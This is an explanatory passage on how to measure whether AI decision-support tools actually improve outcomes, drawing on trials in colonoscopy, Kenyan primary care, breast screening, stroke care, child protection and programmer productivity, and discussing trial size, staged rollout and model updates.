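Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

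| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with the AI. After it was removed, their performance, adjusted for differences between patients, was no better or worse than at the start.

This result conflicts with the Polish one less than it seems to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while theirs had stopped, so any harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Their trial could also have missed a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, close to the drop in Poland. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could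 have hidden some loss. A count of larger growths would also miss any decline limited to small ones, which is plausible because the number of advanced adenomas in Poland stayed steady.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' adenoma detection without AI held steady after an AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster. But ordinary experience over the three years could again have made up for a loss of skill.

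None of these studies included doctors who never used the AI over the same months, so none can separate its effect on skill from everything else that changed. That effect matters even to a hospital that never plans to switch its AI off, because it changes how much the AI appears to help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 points, and they suspect that some of this gain arose because doctors had become worse at working without it. In their own data, detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided procedures from the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in procedures from before the AI arrived. A trial that randomly assigned some doctors never to use the AI would show which comparison better reflects the AI's effect.

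## Measuring whether the people affected are better off

The colonoscopy studies measured how often doctors found growths. This detection rate is a process measure, which shows how well someone did the work. But people have colonoscopies to avoid bowel cancer, and it can take many years to find out whether that worked. Whether the patient gets cancer is a downstream outcome, meaning something that happens to the decision subject afterwards.

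Researchers can detect an improvement in process measures, such as the quality of clinic notes, with far fewer patients than they need to detect an improvement in health. Every clinic visit produces a note that someone can grade, but very few visits lead to a death or a hospital stay. The risk is that these measures improve while patients do no better.

A useful outcome responds to the decision and matters to the person affected. After a visit for a cough, death is a poor measure because hardly any deaths depend on what the clinician decided, and the length of the clinical note is a poor one because it matters little to patients, even though it responds at once. Vanderbilt University's *AI-driven clinical decision support to reduce hospital-acquired venous thromboembolism* (2025) describes a trial of an AI tool meant to help doctors decide which hospital patients need treatment to prevent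 blood clots. The researchers count the clots, which meets both conditions because clots are dangerous and the treatment decision is meant to prevent them. The trial runs until September 2027.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship instead of a medical degree. In early 2025, Penda gave half of its officers a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge the warning but can keep the original decision.

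Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared officers with and without the tool over 39,849 visits, after Penda had split them in half at random within each clinic. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After the first month, which gave officers time to get used to the tool, those who had it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Errors were common in both groups. The published figures imply that about 57 percent of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with about 49 percent with it.

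The physicians could judge only what the officers had written down, and the tool prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. An officer who listens to a child's chest and records it will look better than one who listens but doesn't record it, so fuller notes could explain some of the improvement. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes, it found a larger fall in treatment errors, 22 percent. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also been checking the notes as officers wrote them.

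Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 39 percent responded. Among those who did, 3.8 percent of patients whose officers had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The calls also showed that patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9 percent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 percent), perhaps because they felt that the officer had taken them seriously. A trial that counted visits to other clinics as failures might therefore favour officers who hand out unnecessary antibiotics.

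Two patients died in cases where the tool might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose officer had no access to the tool, which was running silently for research and produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was an infant with a fever and low oxygen whose officer did have access. The alerts recommended oxygen, but they didn't appear reliably in that first month, and the researchers couldn't establish whether the officer saw them.

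### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AI Consult that measured its effect on patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians reviewed each reported event. None of them knew whether a patient's officer had the tool.

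This definition is a compromise, because only 31 patients in the analysis died or went to hospital, far too few for a comparison. Adding milder events raised the number to 196, but some of those events are less important, and patients' expectations may affect whether they come back. The definition also counts inappropriate prescriptions, although these are a process measure.

The tool clearly improved the notes, according to physicians who graded 2,000 of them, but it did not clearly change how patients fared. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more common with the tool. For a rare event, an odds ratio of 0.77 means that the event was roughly 23 percent less common with the tool.

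| | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the note | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the note | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Comprehensive note | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospital stay | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

Although the treatment plans were better with the tool, the researchers found no matching improvement in the specific decisions they checked. Among patients with a high fever, for example, 46 percent received correct antibiotic treatment (or correctly received none) without the tool and 42 percent with it. That comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the tool may have changed the plans officers wrote more than the treatment they gave.

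### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favours the tool. News reports differ in which result they give. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports a 23 percent decrease that was not statistically significant.

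The likely reason is that the two groups of officers worked in different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with the tool starts at a disadvantage. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

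| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both together | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures at each clinic, but it looks harmful when the clinics' figures are combined. Agweyu and colleagues' analysis adjusts for differences between clinics and between officers, so it mostly compares patients at the same clinic.

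The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics that the tool didn't cause. But it relies on a statistical model, and the adjustment changed the odds ratio from about 1.08 to 0.77, a larger change than the estimated effect. Randomizing officers within each clinic, as Penda did for the earlier study, would have made the result depend much less on the model.

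### What the officers did with the alerts

Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of these cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 521 in which the officer had not fully followed the advice.

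Encouragement from managers seems to affect how officers respond to alerts. After the first month of the 2025 study, Penda began coaching its officers and telling each one how often they left red alerts unresolved. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. It stayed at about 40 percent in the other group, whose alerts were hidden. The fall in treatment errors was 4 percent before the coaching, which is compatible with no effect, and 13 percent afterwards. The 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool because Agweyu and colleagues wanted to know what it does in routine care.

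The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and some in the control group may have used the tool in the earlier study, which ended four days before the trial began. Officers seem to have learned from the tool during that study, since the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent. Any such learning in the control group would make the tool's effect in the trial look smaller.

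### How many patients a trial needs

Rare outcomes require large trials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from a failure rate of *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual level of significance, a trial needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, that is 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800. Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers instead of patients, and they assumed that this clustering of patients by officer would multiply the number by 1.5.

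| Failure rate with the tool (2.0% without it) | Patients per group | Total after allowing for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,400 |
| 1.75% | 46,200 | 139,000 |

The researchers planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 to 1 percent and aimed for 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that effect.

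Given the results of the 2025 study, even a reduction of a quarter may have been too much to hope for. If the tool prevents 13 percent of treatment errors, and every treatment failure results from such an error, failures would also fall by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.75 percent. The true effect could be smaller, because some patients stay ill after perfect treatment, or larger, because red alerts concentrate on the most dangerous errors. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, also told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people, although he may have based that figure on a different calculation.

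The trial therefore doesn't show whether the tool is useful. The best estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval from 13 fewer to 1 more. The tool probably doesn't halve treatment failures. But the language model costs 4 cents per patient, so if the tool prevents 5 failures per 1,000, each one costs about $8 to prevent, not counting staff time and software.

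The trial provides weaker evidence about rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital stays among its 4,693 patients to the tool. When something happens to none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the tool could in principle cause some 250 serious events a year. Nothing suggests that it does, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

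Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. An officer who diagnoses high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later, but the trial's results would not include that benefit.

### Trials with clearer results

An effect on patients is easier to look for in breast screening, because the AI and the radiologist work on one well-defined question and effective treatment exists. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled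 screening. These tend to be more aggressive than the cancers that screening finds.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. They could, which is called a non-inferiority result. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result with the words "fewer missed cancer cases". Proving a reduction of this size would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

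Screening with AI found significantly more of the cancers. The percentages in the table imply about 338 cancers found with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76. But there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, and that difference should have been much larger if all 76 would otherwise have appeared before the next screening. Both numbers are uncertain, but many of the extra cancers were probably slower-growing. Finding them early may save lives later, or it may mean treating some women for a cancer that would never have harmed them. The number of cancers detected doesn't show which of these happens, and two years of follow-up is too short to settle it fully.

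The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a health service could reasonably adopt the AI for that reason alone, as long as women do no worse.

Outcomes did improve in a large stroke trial in China. Zhang, Ding, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomized 77 hospitals with 21,603 stroke patients. The system analysed brain scans and recommended treatment. According to BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026), patients at hospitals with the system had 27 percent fewer strokes, heart attacks and related deaths over the next 12 months. People who have just had a stroke are at high risk of another, and doctors have drugs that lower the risk, so better decisions could help more than in a clinic that mostly sees coughs and fevers.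 The hospitals received the scan analysis and the recommendations together, so the comparison can't show how much the scan analysis contributed.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, in which an AI read heart tracings and warned physicians about patients at high risk of dying. Iapoce (2024) reports in *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality* that significantly fewer patients died within 90 days, but that it is unclear exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Another hospital would need to know what the physicians did differently before it could expect the same result.

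### Deciding which children to visit

Child protection agencies in the United States receive far more reports of abuse and neglect than they can investigate. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which families to visit. An algorithm used a family's past contact with the agency to score each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. The researchers randomized 4,681 children by household, and children kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

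The agency's own records would have been a poor measure of outcomes. Removal to foster care is an agency decision, so a fall in removals could mean that children were safer or that social workers were less willing to remove them. New reports depend on who happens to see the child. With the tool, reports from police fell by 12.5 percent and those from education professionals rose by 7.6 percent, though chance could explain both changes. Grimon and Mills therefore obtained hospital records for the whole state and built an index of harm from six kinds of visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, including those for injuries and drug exposure.

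The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the tool (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the agency removed to foster care scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent (*p* = 0.068). These results are encouraging but fragile, because the researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of the visits gave a *p*-value of 0.10. But all six kinds of visit fell while less urgent hospital visits did not, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals.

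Social workers seem to have chosen better which children to visit among those with similar scores. They made no more visits in total, and they didn't visit children with high scores more often than before. Children with high scores often come from families the agency already knows well, and another visit may add little. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score made teams think harder about what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills calculate that a rule requiring visits to high-scoring children would probably have done worse than the teams did.

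Investigations are intrusive and sometimes traumatic, so they can also harm the families they are meant to help. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk scores far more often than other children with below-average scores, but with it the rates were similar. The size of this change is very uncertain because only 170 children in the trial were Black, but an evaluation that counted only hospital visits would not have shown the change.

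### When good predictions don't help

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted graduation well but may have done little to help students. From 2012 to 2023, it estimated each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) found in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* that 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of high-risk students. The system's AUC was 0.80.

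Nobody had randomized the warnings, so Perdomo and colleagues used the cut-offs between labels. Students just on either side of a cut-off are practically the same but get different labels. If a high-risk label leads schools to give useful help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. They estimated a jump of about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 12. That is compatible with a large benefit or none, and it applies only to students near the cut-off. They also cite a randomized trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on the other measures.

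One possible problem is that the system targeted individual students rather than schools and districts. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all dropouts in the state. Perdomo and colleagues argue that directing help to students based on their school and district would have done as much good as scoring each one, and would be simpler and cheaper. In an interview with The Markup (2023), Perdomo called this a "much more actionable" way to improve graduation. The individual scores were also biased. Among students with a real 80 percent chance of graduating, white students scored about 35 percent and others about 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have put white students ahead of equally at-risk classmates of other races.

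Even with an unbiased risk score, choosing the people at highest risk can be a mistake, because they aren't always the ones who would benefit most from help. Suppose a school can tutor ten students. Ten have an 80 percent chance of dropping out, which tutoring would lower to 75 percent. Another ten have a 40 percent chance, which tutoring would lower to 20 percent. Tutoring the first group would prevent half a dropout on average, compared with two for the second group. But a school that selected students by risk would tutor the first group, even if its risk scores were perfectly accurate. The social workers in Colorado may have avoided this mistake by asking whether a visit would help.

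Sometimes no available action makes much difference. Most people with a cold, for example, recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another author of the Kenyan trial, says in the University of Birmingham announcement that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may barely change outcomes in primary care. The bail trial in Dane County may have had the same problem, if bail changes few defendants' behaviour.

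In other cases an effective action exists but people don't carry it out. Officers in the Kenyan trial judged about half of the adults they assessed to be at risk of diabetes, but only 5.8 percent of those patients got a test without the tool and 5.1 percent with it. Of the patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, 24 percent started treatment without the tool and 17 percent with it. A tool that only improved the diagnosis would do little for patients who don't start treatment. A hospital or clinic should look for the obstacle, whether it is money, supplies or the patient's reluctance, before paying for better predictions.

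Evaluators can find such obstacles only if someone records what happened after each warning. Wisconsin's schools had no prescribed response to a high-risk label, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that nobody systematically collected data on what they did. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and resources to help. Without data on the schools' responses, we can't tell whether students labeled high-risk got no extra help or got help that didn't work. More tutors might solve the first problem but wouldn't solve the second.

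## Carrying a result from the test to everyday use

Wisconsin had used its dropout warnings for about a decade before researchers estimated whether the warnings helped students. An institution can find out sooner whether a tool helps by introducing it in stages, starting with cheap tests that could show it isn't worth having.

| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Advice that comes too late, is often wrong for local patients or hardly ever differs from what staff already do | How staff respond to the advice |
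| Written cases with real users | A display that staff misread, or one that leads them to follow bad advice | Whether they behave the same way at work |
| Small live pilot | Advice that staff ignore, and common harms | Rare harms, and any benefit of a realistic size |
| Randomized rollout | No benefit, if the trial is big enough | The effect of later versions, or in other places |
| Monitoring after launch | Sudden faults and changes in use | Whether patients still do better than they would without the tool |

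### One tool in five stages

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads the record of each emergency patient with abdominal pain and recommends whether to order a scan. The hospital's doctors make the right choice for 85 percent of these patients. For simplicity, a needless scan and a missed illness count as equally bad.

The hospital first runs the software for three months, storing its advice without showing it to anyone. For 600 of the 2,000 patients, the advice comes too late, because the software can't produce it until blood results arrive, and by then the doctor has decided. For the other 1,400, the advice differs from the doctor's decision 140 times. The hospital checks the scans and phones patients a month later, and finds that the software was right in 90 of these cases and the doctor in 50. If doctors don't change decisions that match the advice, showing it to them can correct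 at most 90 decisions in 2,000. If that number had been 5, the hospital could have ended the test at this stage.

As Wang and Baiocchi note, silent running also lets researchers in a later trial record the advice that the control group doesn't see. But the software may detect an emergency when nobody is looking at its output, as AI Consult did before one patient's death in Nairobi, so the hospital should decide in advance who checks the most urgent alerts.

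Next, 40 of the hospital's doctors work through written cases, including some in which the software was wrong. When they disagree with the software, they follow its advice 60 percent of the time if it is right and 50 percent if it is wrong. At those rates, the doctors would have made 0.6 × 90 − 0.5 × 50 = 29 more correct decisions per 2,000 patients in the silent period. The doctors say they can't tell what the advice is based on, so the hospital changes the screen to show the main finding behind each recommendation. In a second round they follow wrong advice only 20 percent of the time, and the expected gain rises to 44. Simulated users might have caught some faults in the screen earlier, but not reliably enough to replace the doctors.

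Ten volunteers then use the software with 300 real patients. They open the advice only half the time, which cuts the expected gain to 22. The software harms none of the patients, but a pilot of this size could still miss a harm that affects 1 patient in 100. The hospital could also ask staff to try to make the software fail, which is called red teaming. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, includes red teaming among its methods for testing AI where people will use it.

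A gain of 22 in 2,000 would raise the share of correct decisions from 85 to 86.1 percent. A trial needs about 48,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain, assuming that the clustering of patients by doctor increases the required number by half. The hospital would take six years to see that many patients, so it joins 11 others of the same size and finishes in six months. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, get the software at the start, and the rest get it after the trial. Doctors with the software make 18 more correct decisions per 2,000 patients than those without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 to 33.

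Once every doctor has the software, there is no comparison group. The hospital can still track how often advice arrives in time, how often doctors open it, how often they reject it, and how many scans the software recommends. If the software suddenly recommends scans for 45 percent of patients instead of 30, the laboratory may have changed the units in its blood results. A slow loss of benefit is much harder to detect with these measures.

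### What can change after the test

A new version of the model can help less even if it is more accurate. Suppose the next version is still right in 90 disagreements but wrong in 30 instead of 50. The doctors had learned where the old version went wrong, but the new one makes unfamiliar mistakes, so they follow 60 percent of its advice whether it is right or wrong. If they open all the advice, the gain falls from 44 to 0.6 × 90 − 0.6 × 30 = 36.

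An update to the screen could do similar damage. Displaying the main finding accounted for 15 of those 44 decisions, and a designer who removed it to save space would lose them without changing the model. The users and patients may also differ from those in the test. Doctors who volunteer for a pilot probably like new software more than their colleagues do, and patients at a children's hospital have other causes of abdominal pain.

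Full use can also cause problems that partial use doesn't. Ten doctors who order a few more scans hardly affect the queue for the scanner, but if every doctor does so, all patients may wait longer. Programmers seem to have hit a similar bottleneck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made people more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, the delay came from code review, because reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also describes developers writing much more code but releasing much less additional software. A trial that timed individual programmers would have missed this. The effect may also change as people get used to the tool, which a short trial would miss.

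### METR's studies of programmers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, has spent two years trying to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. Its studies compare people doing real work with and without AI, though the work doesn't involve decisions that affect a patient or defendant. They also show how quickly a good study design can stop working.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing reported bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. Defining the tasks first matters because AI can lead people to write longer code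 or split their work into more pieces, which looks like higher output if researchers count lines or updates. When AI was allowed, developers could choose not to use it. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers measured

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saved time. The developers forecast −24 percent. After the study, they believed it had been −20 percent. The measured value was +19 percent, with a confidence interval from +2 to +39. So for a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed about 48 minutes with it, but they had needed about 71. Experts in economics and machine learning forecast −39 and −38 percent.

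The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task, so their overall impression contradicted those reports. A hospital that asks its doctors after a pilot whether a tool saved time could easily get the same kind of wrong answer.

Earlier experiments with set exercises had found that AI made programmers faster, by 56 percent in one and 21 percent in another. The first asked people to write a basic web server, an exercise that probably resembles much of what the models trained on. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study, who slowed down with AI, worked on projects they knew well, which averaged more than a million lines of code. The researchers examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence that 5 contributed. They don't claim that the result applies to other programmers or to later models.

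METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers from the first study, AI cut task time by 18 percent, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, it cut task time by 4 percent, with a confidence interval from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust these figures. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, although lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably contributed. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but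 that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Some worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

A study can understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose every task takes an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for half of the tasks and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25 percent of the time overall. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving falls to 17 percent, and if they withhold all of them, it falls to zero.

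The data weakly support this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent across all tasks, but 12 percent on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, and by more than its figures suggest, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

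Surveys avoid the problem of refusal but rely on people's impressions, which were wrong in 2025. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements.

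METR considered randomizing developers instead of tasks. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join if they risked losing AI altogether. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a different approach, which it piloted in November. All participants had AI and did the same task, making a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

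Nobody has to give up AI in this design, so refusal should be much less of a problem. But the comparison can't show how either group would have done without AI, and a task the researchers chose may be as unrepresentative as the web server was. To learn whether a tool is better than nothing, a hospital should run its randomized trial before doctors depend on the tool. It may already be too late to do this for some uses of chatbots, since doctors in the control group can open one on their phones.

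### When models change faster than trials

The best argument against such trials is that they take too long. By the time the Oxford chatbot study came out, much stronger models had replaced the ones it tested. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows how large such changes can be. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human's on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out and on 15.8 percent in the latest results. The top score more than quadrupled in under eight months. A hospital that waits for a trial may get good evidence about a model that no one would choose any more.

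One approach is to test a whole workflow, including the model, the screen and the rules for using them, and then keep it fixed. The result then applies to what a hospital uses, at least while its staff and patients stay much the same. This works well for a narrow tool such as an AI that reads mammograms, especially if the hospital runs the model on its own computers. It works less well for a chatbot on a company's servers, because the company can withdraw the old version. The hospital also goes without any improvements while the workflow stays fixed.

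Some people who make this reply mean that the hospital can change the model as long as the rest of the workflow stays the same. Parts of a result may well still hold after such a change. If doctors leave half the advice unopened, a better model won't fix that or shorten the queue for a scan. But the size of the benefit depends on which cases the model gets wrong and whether doctors notice, and a new version can change both.

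A hospital could also keep randomizing after launch. Suppose the 12 invented hospitals hide the advice for a random 5 percent of their patients. In three months they would have 1,200 patients without advice and 22,800 with it, enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points. The software's expected benefit was only 1.1 points, so the comparison would reveal serious harm but could not confirm that each new version still helps. Any loss of skill among the doctors would also inflate the measured benefit.

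If the hospitals randomly gave half the doctors the new version and half the old one, they could detect a difference of about 1.5 points in the same time. Staff are less likely to object to this, as in METR's latest pilot. Continuous randomization is therefore a good way for a large group of hospitals to compare versions, but a single hospital would have too few patients.

The quickest response is to repeat a short user test for each version. In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026), Singapore's government technology agency tried something similar for chatbots that answer questions from its staff and others. The researchers asked each of eight testers to create at least 30 test cases and run them on three successive snapshots of an application. People label some of the answers, and language models score the rest only if their scores agree well enough with the human labels.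 Tan and colleagues warn that if teams repeat this after every small change, reviewers may skip the labelling and rely on the models' scores alone. The method also tests only a chatbot's answers, not what people decide after reading them.

The invented hospital could save doctors' time by first running the new version silently beside the old one. Suppose the two give different advice for 60 of 2,000 patients. If doctors respond to the same advice in the same way, the switch can change at most 60 decisions, and the hospital can build its user test from those cases. A short test is probably enough if the differences are few and minor. If the new version disagrees with the old one for 400 patients, or often changes its advice about dangerous illnesses, the hospital has good reason to run another trial. This shortcut works less well for a chatbot, because its wording varies with every conversation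 and a more persuasive answer can change a decision even when the advice is the same.

The objection is right that none of these replies gives a quick way to find out how much the newest model improves patients' health. It is weaker as an argument against testing at all, because silent running and written cases take only weeks or months, and these stages show whether advice arrives in time and whether doctors can tell when it is wrong. A hospital also doesn't have to use the newest model. If a tested version clearly helps patients, an untested one has to be safe as well as more accurate to be worth switching to.

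### Standards and programmes

Medicine has reporting standards for two of the five stages. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early live tests such as the small pilot and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers who follow it report how often users agreed with the AI, how users' performance changed as they gained experience, and any changes to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, covers randomized trials and adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for trial reports. The added items include the exact version of the AI, the expertise its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and any analysis of its errors.

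These details help another hospital judge whether a result applies to its own staff and software. But both standards cover only how a study is reported, so a hospital can follow them perfectly and still run a trial that is too small. CONSORT-AI also extends the 2010 edition of CONSORT, which was replaced in 2025.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing tests for a wider range of AI applications in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe its pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Five organizations submitted seven applications. The pilot combined model testing, in which an application answers a fixed set of prompts, with red teaming and field testing. Field testers used a chatbot to plan a trip, plan a meal or learn about a television series without spoilers. They talked to it for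 as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

In its published questionnaires, NIST (2025) asked testers whether the information seemed accurate and how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. NIST didn't check whether anyone cooked it or became ill from it, and had no comparison group without AI. So NIST observed real conversations in this field testing, but not the decisions and outcomes that followed them.

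The pilot's scores show that tests with and without users can differ. On a scale where 10 is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, which had no users, and 2.80 in field testing, which did. A travel planner scored higher in field testing, at 2.36 compared with 0.72. The fixed prompts for the meal planner included a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", so they may simply have been harder than what real users asked. In all three published examples, the overall score equals the worst score from the three levels of testing, so the meal planner's overall 6.30 came entirely from the test without users.

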